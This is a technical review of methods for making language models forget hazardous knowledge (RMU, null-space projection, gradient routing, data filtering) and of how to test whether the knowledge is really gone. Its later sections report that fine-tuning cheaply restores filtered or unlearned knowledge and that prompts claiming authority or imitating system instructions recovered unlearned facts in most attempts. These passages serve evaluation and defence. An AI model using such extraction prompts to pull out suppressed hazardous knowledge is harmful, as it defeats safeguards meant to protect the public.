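Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on a model's activations instead of its answers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU together with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of hazardous knowledge with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, hacking and chemistry. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to or resembles the truly hazardous material.

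RMU needs a layer, a random direction u of length 1, and a large number c. For each token, the two losses are

forget loss = ‖h − c·u‖²

retain loss = ‖h − h₀‖²

where h is the activation at the chosen layer during training and h₀ is the original model's activation for the same token. Suppose a token in a text about pathogens has the activation (1, 2), u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10. The target is then (6, 8), and the forget loss starts at 5² + 6² = 61. Training pulls every token of the forget set towards this one long, meaningless vector, and later layers can no longer make sense of the text. For a token in the retain set, the loss starts at zero and rises if the activation moves.

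Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this forget loss has a lowest value, which the model reaches when the activation equals c·u. Li and colleagues changed the weights of only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it. RMU becomes less effective if c isn't large compared with the layer's usual activations, and this is a problem in middle and late layers.

The forget set consisted of biology papers and of hacking-related documents from GitHub, a code-sharing site. The retain set was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table gives the original 2024 scores before and after unlearning. MT-Bench tests conversation.

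| Model | Dangerous biology | Hacking | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

RMU reduced the models' scores on both subjects almost to the level of guessing and lowered their general-knowledge scores by one or two points. None of the three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B came close to this result. A low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, and a later analysis of the same model, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, disputes how deep the change goes.

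The MMLU average also hides Zephyr-7B's loss of introductory virology and computer security, which Li and colleagues had wanted to preserve along with the general biology and computer science it kept. Training on WikiText gave the model no specific signal to keep those subjects. Li and colleagues had collected retain sets of harmless biology and computing texts, but RMU worked better without them, because training on material so close to the forget set could teach the model what it was supposed to lose. WikiText also contains no harmful requests, so training on it doesn't directly protect refusals.

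### Changing only selected weights

RMU restricts unlearning to a few layers. A developer can be more selective by scoring individual weights, as researchers do to protect refusals. Selective synaptic dampening, the method that Foster and colleagues proposed, requires no training. It calculates two Fisher scores for each weight, one on the forget set and one on all the training data. The second stands in for a score on the retain set, and the developer has to calculate it only once. If the forget score is more than k times the overall score, the method shrinks the weight:

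new weight = old weight × λ × (overall score / forget score)

The result can never be larger than the old weight. In most of the image tests, k was 10 and λ was 1. With these settings, a weight of 0.8 with an overall score of 2 has a threshold of 10 × 2 = 20. If its forget score is 50, it shrinks to 0.8 × 2/50 = 0.032. If its forget score is 15, it stays at 0.8, even though it is over seven times as important for the forget set as for the data in general. Any weight changed under these settings loses at least 90% of its value.

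The method worked well on image classifiers. To remove rockets from a model that recognised 100 kinds of object, it changed 1.7% of the weights. The model no longer recognised any rockets, and its accuracy on the other classes fell only from 76.3% to 74.5%. Retraining without rockets gave 72.8% accuracy on those classes and took half an hour, while the method took two minutes.

The method worked much less well in a language model. When Li and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B, accuracy on dangerous biology fell by 13.5 points, to 50.2%, but the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge that the model should have kept, fell further, by 17.4 points, to 40.7%. They were testing the method as a rival to their own, so they may not have found its best settings. Still, a class of photographs with its own label is probably easier to isolate than a branch of biology, which shares its vocabulary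 and much of its reasoning with the rest of the subject.

Saliency-masked unlearning limits training to selected weights instead of shrinking weights directly. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calculates the gradient of the loss on the forget set and selects the weights with the largest gradients, usually half of them. It then gives the forget images random wrong labels and trains only the selected weights, with a retain loss on the remaining images.

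In one experiment, a classifier was trained to forget a random 10% of its training images, then compared with a model retrained without them. The four measures included test accuracy and whether an attacker could tell which images the classifier had seen. The average gap was 1.2 points when random labels were combined with a mask of chosen weights, and 7.2 points with random labels alone. When the classifier had to forget half of its images, the gaps were 2.7 and 6.7 points. In an image generator, a random mask did worse than the chosen one: the generator produced noise when prompted for the forgotten class and poorer pictures of some other classes.

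However, the mask is based only on the forget set, so a weight with a large gradient there can change even if every other subject depends on it. The retain loss therefore has to protect those subjects. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) also rejects weight saliency, after which the method is named, as the reason for the improvement.

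### Removing the harmful part of each step

A mask either allows a weight to change or doesn't. Orthogonal-gradient methods instead allow changes to any weight, but remove the part of each unlearning step that would disturb the retain set. As *UNO* (2025) explains, gradient ascent damages retained knowledge when the forget gradient overlaps strongly with the retain gradient. The basic remedy subtracts the overlap:

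g_f − (g_f · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

where g_f is the gradient of the forget loss and g_r that of the retain loss. If g_f is (2, 1) and g_r is (1, 0), the step follows (0, 1), and a small move in that direction leaves the retain loss almost unchanged.

An average retain gradient can hide harm to individual examples. Suppose g_r is the average of (1, 1) for one example and (1, −1) for another. A step against (0, 1) then lowers the first example's loss and raises the second's by the same amount. The average is also close to zero on material that a model has learned well, which makes its direction unreliable. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) therefore makes the forget gradient perpendicular to the gradient of every retain example in the current batch. In a model with two weights, these two examples would leave no direction to move in. In a model with billions of weights, a batch of 32 examples rules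 out at most 32 directions and leaves plenty of others, but the step can still harm examples outside the batch.

Even a perfect projection leaves some harm, because the gradient describes the loss only near the current weights. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) derives what remains after one projected step:

change in retain loss ≈ ½η² × (curvature of the retain loss along the step)

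Here the curvature also includes the length of the projected gradient. Halving the learning rate η cuts the harm per step to a quarter, but unlearning then needs twice as many steps to cover the same distance, so the total harm is roughly halved.

### Unlearning in the null space

Null-space methods protect activations instead of losses. They project updates as GuardSpace does, but calculate the projection from the retain set, so they protect ordinary knowledge rather than the model's response to harmful prompts.

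A strict null space may be very small for a general retain set, so *KUDA* (2026) also allows directions in which the retain activations have only small components, and projects each unlearning gradient onto the enlarged space. *Nullify* (2026) applies the same idea without training. It adds a correction to the activations while the model runs, designed to nearly vanish for prompts the model should handle normally. The weights still contain the knowledge to be forgotten, so this is useful only to a developer who controls how the model runs.

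Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, combine the projection with LoRA and also specify what the model should say instead. Another language model writes a safe reply to each forget question in advance. If the question asks what an invented author's father does for a living, the reply explains that this is private family information and offers to discuss literature. Training then minimises

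loss on safe reply − λ₁ × loss on original answer + λ₂ × retain loss

The middle term is gradient ascent and has no lowest value, so the projection and the retain loss have to limit the damage. Ju and colleagues report that accuracy on the hazardous subjects in the WMDP test fell to near chance, while the model kept its broad knowledge and its knowledge of neighbouring subjects better than with other methods. However, a model can learn to refuse a question while still knowing the answer.

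The method that Wang and colleagues published in November 2026, UUE, doesn't specify a reply. It inserts a square matrix, or adapter, after the MLP block in each of six or seven middle layers. The adapter starts as the identity matrix, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. Unlearning then takes three steps in each layer:

1. Run the retain set through the model and calculate the projector N onto the directions that its activations hardly use.
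2. For each token in the forget set, with activation h, find a small addition that would make the original answer more likely. Call the result a.
3. Change the adapter so that its output for h moves towards −a, the opposite of the activation that supports the answer. Use only directions in N, and penalise large changes with strength λ.

The third step is a least-squares problem, so a formula gives the solution and no further training is necessary. For a single forget activation, the formula reduces to something simple. The output moves a fraction

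n / (n + λ)

of the way from h to −a, where n is the squared length of Nh, the part of the activation that lies in the protected set's unused directions.

The next table shows how closely the model's answers on TOFU matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. A good score is close to the retrained model's.

| Model and number of authors removed | Forget set: before | Forget set: UUE | Forget set: retrained | Retain set: before | Retain set: UUE | Retain set: retrained |
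|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5B, 2 authors | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Phi-1.5B, 10 authors | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Llama-2-7B, 2 authors | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Llama-2-7B, 10 authors | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

UUE removed most of what retraining would have removed. It did little harm to the small Phi model but lowered the Llama model's retain score by 7 to 9 points out of 100. Some answers were also broken. For example, when asked where one author was born, the Phi model produced "I can't reliably the birthplace."

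UUE scored higher on forget quality than all the older methods in the comparison, but only one of its four results passed the 0.05 threshold, at 0.054. With ten authors removed, the values were below one in a million, so the test easily distinguished the unlearned models from retrained ones. The comparison may also understate how well the older methods work, because NPO scored 0.001 after removing two authors from Llama-2-7B, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported nearly perfect forget quality on that task.

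The same question arises with hazardous knowledge. The table gives accuracy after unlearning. For RMU, it includes both the results its developers reported and those Wang and colleagues measured. UUE-L is a low-rank version of UUE.

| Model | Method | Dangerous biology | Hacking | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | RMU, original report | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU, rerun | 40.9% | 30.4% | 42.4% |
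| Zephyr-7B | UUE | 37.0% | 33.8% | 48.7% |
| Zephyr-7B | UUE-L | 35.8% | 33.1% | 49.3% |
| Yi-34B | RMU, original report | 30.7% | 29.0% | 70.6% |
| Yi-34B | RMU, rerun | 51.2% | 29.0% | 70.6% |
| Yi-34B | UUE | 45.2% | 27.4% | 71.0% |

UUE looks better overall than the rerun, but compared with the original report, it left much more dangerous biology knowledge in Yi-34B and scored only 0.4 points higher on MMLU. On Zephyr-7B it did worse on all three tests, although the MMLU results aren't strictly comparable because the two teams' starting scores differed. Null-space unlearning has therefore not clearly improved on a method from 2024. Wang and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are more encouraging. UUE reduced accuracy to 31.6% on biology and 22.9% on hacking, while the MMLU score fell from 63.1% to 59.0%.

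The evidence that the projection itself helps is stronger because it comes from comparisons within one set-up. When Wang and colleagues removed the projection, the retain scores on TOFU fell substantially and forget quality also got worse. The choice of layers also mattered. The retain score fell to 0.67 with the adapters in the first six layers of Phi-1.5B, and the forget score was still 0.66 with them in the last six.

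The adapter stays separate from the original weights, so a developer can easily add, adjust or remove it. But if the developer publishes the model with the adapter still separate, anyone can restore the forgotten knowledge by deleting the adapter.

### When both sets need the same directions

In null-space unlearning, the forget activation moves a fraction n/(n + λ) of the way to its target. If λ is 1, it moves 90% of the way when n is 9, 9% when n is 0.1, and not at all when n is zero. When n is zero, the retain set uses every direction that the forget activation does, so no change to the adapter can move the forget activation without also affecting the retain set.

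When n is small but not zero, a developer can still make the change by lowering λ, but the update has to be large. If the unused part of the activation has a length of 0.1, the change in the adapter must be about ten times as large as the movement it produces. Inputs that the retain set doesn't cover have no protection from such a change. Wang and colleagues found that weaker penalties led to more forgetting and more collateral loss. They also tried protecting fewer directions by raising the threshold for an unused direction tenfold, which hardly changed the forget score for Phi-1.5B but lowered the retain score from 0.923 to 0.908.

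The other methods run into the same obstacle in different ways. Selective synaptic dampening leaves a weight alone if it matters about equally to both sets, so whatever the forget set stores there survives. A saliency mask may select that weight, and then the retain loss has to resist the change. If the forget gradient is parallel to a retain gradient, subtracting the overlap leaves nothing. Without a projection, training on the combined loss can settle only where

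forget gradient = −α × retain gradient

At such a point, unless both gradients are zero, further forgetting would harm the retain set, and further repair would restore some of what the model had forgotten. Adjusting α changes the balance between forgetting and retention but doesn't remove the conflict.

A later round of unlearning can undo an earlier one, so *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) keeps new updates out of the directions that past forget sets used. Each completed request therefore leaves fewer directions for the next. Selective synaptic dampening is also limited in how many requests it can handle, because without a repair step the retained abilities eventually decline.

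The overlap between two subjects inside a model depends partly on the model, and a better choice of layer or coordinates may separate them further. Some of the overlap is in the subjects themselves. Research on viral vectors, which carry genes into cells, contributes to gene therapy but could also help someone build a weapon, and defenders of computer systems need much of what attackers know. If a fact belongs in both the forget set and the retain set, the developer has to decide which use matters more. Li and colleagues suggest offering the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. The developer then has to secure the original, which still contains everything the public version was meant to forget.

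## Can knowledge be placed from the start where it can be removed?

Unlearning methods have to locate knowledge of a subject in a network that was never organised by subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives this as a reason why a few steps of hostile fine-tuning defeat current methods. A developer who controls the original training can organise the model differently. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to make a network store what it learns from chosen examples in chosen weights, which the developer deletes after training.

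Gradient routing uses masks to limit which parts of the network each training example can change. The mask depends on the example's label, whereas developers who freeze safety weights use the same mask for every example. The model still calculates its answer in the usual way, and the mask is applied afterward, when the network is updated.

### One step with a label and one without

In a simple hypothetical model, the output is (r + f)x, where r is an ordinary weight and f is the removable one. Both weights start at zero. Every example about the unwanted subject has input 1 and target output 1, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.5.

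The first example has a label. The output is 0, so the gradient is −1 for both weights. The mask multiplies r's gradient by 0 and f's by 1, so r stays at 0 and f rises to 0.5.

The second example is about the same subject, but nobody has labelled it, so no mask applies. Before the update, the output is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.5 for both weights, so each weight rises by 0.25. The model then answers correctly, with r = 0.25 and f = 0.75. Deleting f cuts the output to 0.25.

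If the developer had discarded the labelled example instead, the unlabelled one alone would have raised r to 0.5. The difference is much larger with ten labelled examples. Routing them would bring f to 0.999, so the unlabelled example that followed would add only 0.0005 to r. If the developer discarded all ten, r would still reach 0.5.

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Training on labelled examples builds up the removable part, which then reduces the error on related unlabelled examples, leaving less for the other weights to learn. Nardo (2025) argues similarly in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* that training doesn't push a model to store dangerous knowledge twice if it can always use the removable part.

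In a network with several layers, absorption can also reinforce itself. If a signal passes through weight *a* and then weight *b*, the gradient on *a* contains *b* as a factor. Suppose labelled examples have strengthened the removable path, so that *b* is 1 there and 0.1 on the ordinary path. The same error then changes *a* ten times as much on the removable path, so more of the learning from unlabelled examples happens there too.

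### Does unlabelled material really gather there?

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove what the model learned from stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands, about 20% of the data. They added extra neurons to some layers, routed selected words from the labelled forest stories to them, deleted the neurons after training, and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair it. When some forest stories had no label, this method raised the loss on forest stories more than retraining from scratch without the labelled ones. The advantage remained after they retrained each model on 64 forest stories.

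Results from DEMix, a rival design, support this explanation. DEMix has one module for forest stories and another for everything else, and never uses both on the same text. When any forest stories were unlabelled, deleting the forest module lowered the loss on forest stories. The ordinary module had learned about forests from the unlabelled stories, and the forest module could not absorb any of that learning.

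Routing lost its advantage when the labels were complete. Filtered models resisted retraining best, and routing did about as well as RMU, the activation-scrambling method, once the researchers corrected for the general loss of quality that routing caused. That loss grew as they routed more data.

Labels can also describe only part of a topic. In a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single entry of the activations. After training, words such as Oregon, Texas and Sacramento also lined up with that entry. This is weaker evidence than the forest experiment, because related words tend to have similar vectors in any language model.

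Researchers routed 20 words or word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "antibodies", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so they had clearly absorbed far more than virology. The researchers then repaired the model for 32 steps on web text and retrained it on two biology examples. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology, compared with 0.03 on web text. Excluding the 20 routed words from the measurement reduced the biology figure only to 0.17.

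### Selective gradient masking

Cloud and colleagues block gradients at the activations, which also disturbs the gradients that reach earlier layers. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead calculate every gradient normally and then set the ones for protected weights to zero. Their method, selective gradient masking, divides the training data into three groups.

| Training data | Weights used to calculate the answer | Weights updated |
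|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Removable only |
| No confident label | All | All |
| Labelled as ordinary | Ordinary only | Ordinary only |

The last row prepares the model for the deletion, because it has to handle some ordinary text without the removable weights throughout training.

In the first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed its knowledge of Spanish. They had reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish. To imitate a classifier that misses some Spanish stories, they left some unlabelled. With 1% unlabelled, the final loss on Spanish was almost as high as in a model that had never seen Spanish, and higher than in a model whose filter had missed the same 1%. However, the model learned English more slowly,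 and ended up about as good at it as the filtered model had been after 80% of its training.

To measure how much Spanish leaked into the ordinary weights, the researchers compared the model with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish data had no label, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after the deletion it did only as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. The leakage was therefore about 0.7%, whereas a filter that misses 144 million tokens leaks all of them by definition. Leakage also fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

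These leakage figures may make the method look better than it is. Deleting weights can lead the model to give Spanish words such low probabilities that its loss is higher than it would be if it just didn't know Spanish. Shilov and colleagues correct for this in their main comparisons but not in the leakage measurements.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption in the gradients. In a model trained with complete labels, they ran test stories without a mask and measured each update relative to the size of the weights it would change. Spanish stories mostly updated the removable weights, as the absorption account predicts. But the ordinary weights received updates of similar size from both languages. They suggest that the direction of the updates also matters, but they did not measure direction.

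### Biology in Wikipedia

The second experiment used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, which assigns topics to whole articles, so some biology in articles about medicine or chemistry went unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues compared masking with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

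The table gives each loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means that an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 5% of its training compute. The goal is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else. The last column gives the result of a relearning test, in which researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it did as well on biology as the ordinary model.

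| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5–6% | 350 |
| RMU, applied after training | not reported | not reported | not reported | 50 |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. It still reduced knowledge of those subjects much more than the weak filter did, so a developer who mainly wants to keep medicine intact might prefer the weak filter. The filtered models were better at general knowledge than the ordinary model because they used the same compute to train on other articles.

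After RMU, training on 13 million tokens of biology restored the knowledge, compared with 92 million after masking. A generally weaker model might relearn more slowly, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped when their general knowledge matched the masked model's. Masking was then about as durable as the weak filter. The masked model regained biology knowledge faster at first than the filtered model did, which suggests that masking had removed some of it only superficially.

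Repeating the experiment with military history as the unwanted subject gave similar results. All of these models were too small to score meaningfully on tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP, so the evidence consists of losses on text.

### Several removable subjects in one model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at AE Studio and Anthropic, July 2026) applies the idea to larger models. The method adds small modules beside the main MLP in each layer, one for each sensitive subject. A text about virology activates both the main network and the virology module. It always updates the module, but updates the main network only some of the time, with a probability of one half in the main experiments. A higher probability makes the model better at the subject but the separation worse. On some ordinary text, a randomly chosen module also runs, so that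 the main network learns to work with or without it.

Researchers trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One such model roughly matched five models trained separately on filtered data, one with none of the four subjects and four with one subject each. Training those five took five times as much compute.

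The most informative test left half of the data without labels. Roland and colleagues measured the result as a compute ratio, where 0.6 means an ordinary model reaches the same loss after 60% of its training. On removed subjects, the modular model scored 0.60 and the filtered models 0.85. The ratio can't fall to zero because much of a virology paper is ordinary English that any model can predict. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but say nobody has yet tested that explanation directly in their models.

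With complete labels, a simpler method matched the modular model at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In this method, the researchers left all four subjects out of pretraining, then trained a separate LoRA adapter for each. The main reasons to use routing are therefore that labels may be incomplete and that users may need several subjects at once. Switching on all four LoRA adapters made the model worse at everything, while the four modules worked together without loss. Because each module can be switched on or off, one training run gives 16 possible models.

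The gap between models with and without a subject widened with size, which is encouraging for larger models. But Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and the 5-billion-parameter modular model gave an odd result on the subject it was supposed to keep. Their relearning test was also mild. It used about half a million tokens per subject, while Shilov and colleagues used tens of millions.

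*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to larger models during fine-tuning, with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. Its experiments route unwanted behaviour into a removable adapter, so they don't show whether pretraining can confine knowledge of a whole subject to a removable part of a model that size.

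### Leaving the data out

Pretraining data filtering is simpler than any of these methods. The developer removes documents about the unwanted subject before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), first released in August 2025, is the largest public test of this on language models. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data without material related to biological threats, and found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of such material, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training could withstand.

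How well filtering works depends on the classifier. Shilov and colleagues point out that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier was set to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and the filter removed over 8% of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge when someone put it in the prompt or gave the model a search tool. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of models trained with gradient masking.

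In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and its partners published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study of how long the effects of filtering last. Protein language models learn to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences. Developers often publish the weights of these models, and someone could misuse them to help design a pathogen. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

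Filtering out viral proteins barely affected the 3-billion-parameter model's predictions about other proteins. But when the model ranked mutations in viral proteins by their effect, the correlation with laboratory results fell by 0.124 on average. As with language models, filtering had a larger effect on larger models, and its effect on the mutation rankings was statistically significant only in the two largest.

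The loss behind that average varied widely between viruses. Most of it came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the correlation fell by 0.342. For the family that includes influenza, it fell by only 0.018, so on this test filtering would have done almost nothing for a developer worried about pandemic influenza. The models had been best at retroviruses to begin with, and filtering tended to reduce performance more where it had been higher.

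The filter's effect was also cheap to undo. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences until they matched the unfiltered ones. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and cost $47 to $79. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight and token, that is less than half a percent of the compute used in pretraining. Larger models took more compute to restore, and the 3-billion-parameter model needed three to six times as much as the 650-million-parameter one.

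Some of the ability came back even without viral data. When researchers trained the filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed, it made up 63% of its original shortfall on viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead.

The institute calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, which compared filtering with weaker safeguards. Three hundred million tokens is a lot by that standard, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would also cost less than $100. Both estimates assume that the attacker already has the right data. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, but a good collection of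 text about biological weapons may be much harder to assemble, so the missing data could be a bigger obstacle there than the cost of computing.

### Is it worth deciding in advance?

A developer can expect routing to be roughly as durable as filtering at best, because deleting the removable weights is meant to leave a model that resembles a filtered one. If the developer then publishes the weights, anyone with the right data can teach the model the subject again. Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, as Anthropic notes, whereas routing lets the developer give approved laboratories a version with the virology module and everyone else a version without it.

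The full version of the model may be disappointing, however. With the settings that removed biology best, Shilov and colleagues' model was poor at biology even before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85%. Under those settings, only the small removable part could learn from labelled biology articles. When the researchers enlarged that part and let biology update some shared weights, the penalty before deletion fell to 30%, but the penalty after deletion also fell, from 99% to 88%. A developer therefore has to give up some removal to get a useful full version. Roland and colleagues seem to achieve a better trade-off with their modules, but they haven't tested the effect of further training the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which could blur the separation.

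Absorption makes up for many missing labels, so labeling is less of an obstacle than it first appears. Timing is a harder problem, because a developer can't route a subject during pretraining if nobody learns that it's dangerous until a year later.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move knowledge after pretraining in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many blocks, called experts. The method freezes everything the experts share and reserves some experts for hazardous knowledge. Hazardous text updates only the reserved experts, while general text trains the others with the reserved ones switched off. This keeps new hazardous knowledge out of the other experts, but any already there has to decay through lack of use. That decay may be slower than it looks, since Luo and colleagues' models kept grammar rules internally long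 after they had stopped using them. Moving a subject into removable experts could leave a similar hidden copy behind.

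## How can anyone tell whether knowledge is gone?

Unlearning can remove knowledge from a model's weights or only suppress it, leaving it in the weights but unused. The model's test score can be equally low either way. The difference matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then try to recover the suppressed knowledge.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact meaning. Take a question with an answer that nobody could work out from other facts, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the answer had been the other year, the model would have learned that instead. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the final weights would have been no different, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

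I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. If both years are equally likely beforehand and the weights always give away the right one, the mutual information is 1 bit. If they allow a guess that is right 80% of the time, it is still about 0.28 bits. It reaches zero only when the weights are no more use than a coin toss.

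A model's wrong answers can show that it still has the knowledge being tested. Suppose training pushes down the probability of right answers, so that on a four-way question the model gives the right answer a probability of 1% and each wrong answer 33%. The model gets the question wrong, but anyone who picks its least likely answer gets it right. Accuracy far below the 25% expected from guessing is therefore a sign that the knowledge is still there.

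Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a real language model, so researchers try to extract the knowledge instead. The table lists their tests roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What the researcher does | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Asks about the forget set in the usual way | Answers that appear when the wording changes |
| Reworded questions | Changes the wording, format, language or supposed situation | Answers that none of the chosen wordings brings out |
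| Answer probabilities | Compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers | Knowledge that the model scrambles before it reaches the output |
| Internal inspection | Reads or edits the model's activations | Knowledge that the chosen tool can't read |
| Relearning | Retrains the model briefly on related material | Facts that the model hides separately from one another |

If a model gives the correct answer on a test, it still had the knowledge, unless the test itself supplied the answer. A failure shows only that this test didn't elicit the knowledge, since a different test might.

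### Comparing with a model that never learned

The usual test is to ask the model direct questions. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, points out that methods that retrain a model's weights rely on the assumption that its answers to held-out questions are enough to reveal the remaining knowledge. Some other methods leave the weights unchanged and filter or alter what passes through the model while it runs, so the knowledge is still in the weights whatever the test score.

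Forget quality, the main score on TOFU, sets a more demanding target than a low score, because it compares the unlearned model with a reference model that never saw the authors in question. For each question about those authors, TOFU calculates a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of the right answer

TOFU words the right answer slightly differently from the training data and adjusts each answer's probability for length. A model that has learned the answer might give it a probability of 0.6 and the wrong answers an average of 0.06, so the ratio of wrong to right is 0.1. For a model never trained on facts about the author, the ratio will usually be much closer to 1. If unlearning lowers the right answer's probability to 0.01 while the wrong ones average 0.2, the ratio is 20, which distinguishes the model from one never trained on those facts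 as clearly as 0.1 does.

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two models' ratios on all the questions. For every possible value, it calculates the share of each model's ratios below that value, and it takes the largest gap between the two shares. Forget quality is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

The result depends on the number of questions. Forgetting two authors is tested with 40 questions, and a gap of up to about 30 percentage points still gives a p-value above 0.05. Forgetting 20 authors is tested with 400 questions, which lowers the limit to about 10 points. The same gap from the reference can therefore pass on the small task and fail on the large one, which may partly explain why so many methods pass with two authors and fail with ten.

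TOFU's authors are fictional and no pretraining text mentions them, so researchers can produce a reference model just by fine-tuning on the authors that aren't meant to be forgotten. For dangerous biology, they would have to find every relevant document in trillions of tokens of text and repeat the pretraining without it. A developer who could afford that would have little reason to unlearn anything, since the reference would be the better model to publish. The reference models that do exist for such knowledge come mostly from research on filtering and removable modules, where Anthropic and others trained models without the data for comparison.

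Without a reference, researchers usually treat the score a model would get by guessing as the target. That target can be too low, because a model that had never read about a pathogen could still answer some questions about it from general biology.

### Asking in other ways

Forget quality also depends on the questions in TOFU. In *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested six unlearning methods on TOFU and varied the questions. Four of the methods (NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO) retrain the model, while SPUL and ICUL work through the prompt. On standard tests, the models seemed to have forgotten specific information, but different questions and strategic prompts often recovered it.

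According to 何 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成*, adversarial prompts recovered the target information from the retrained models in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts, compared with 87.5% without unlearning. Unlearning therefore lowered the rate against these prompts by only 3.2 to 14.7 points, and 83% to 96% of the original leakage remained.

Interpreting these numbers requires knowing how often the original model leaked. A rate of 72.8% after unlearning would be a modest success if the original model had leaked every time, but would mean that unlearning had achieved almost nothing if it had leaked only 75% of the time. The rate for a model never trained on the invented authors would be just as useful, because some details about them are easy to guess.

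The success rate also varied with the form of the question. Prompts that claimed special authority or imitated system instructions succeeded 86.6% of the time on average, almost as often as without unlearning. Multiple-choice questions succeeded least often, at 45% to 70%. The WMDP test of hazardous knowledge is entirely multiple choice, so if the same pattern holds there, a low score is weaker evidence of what a model would reveal in open conversation.

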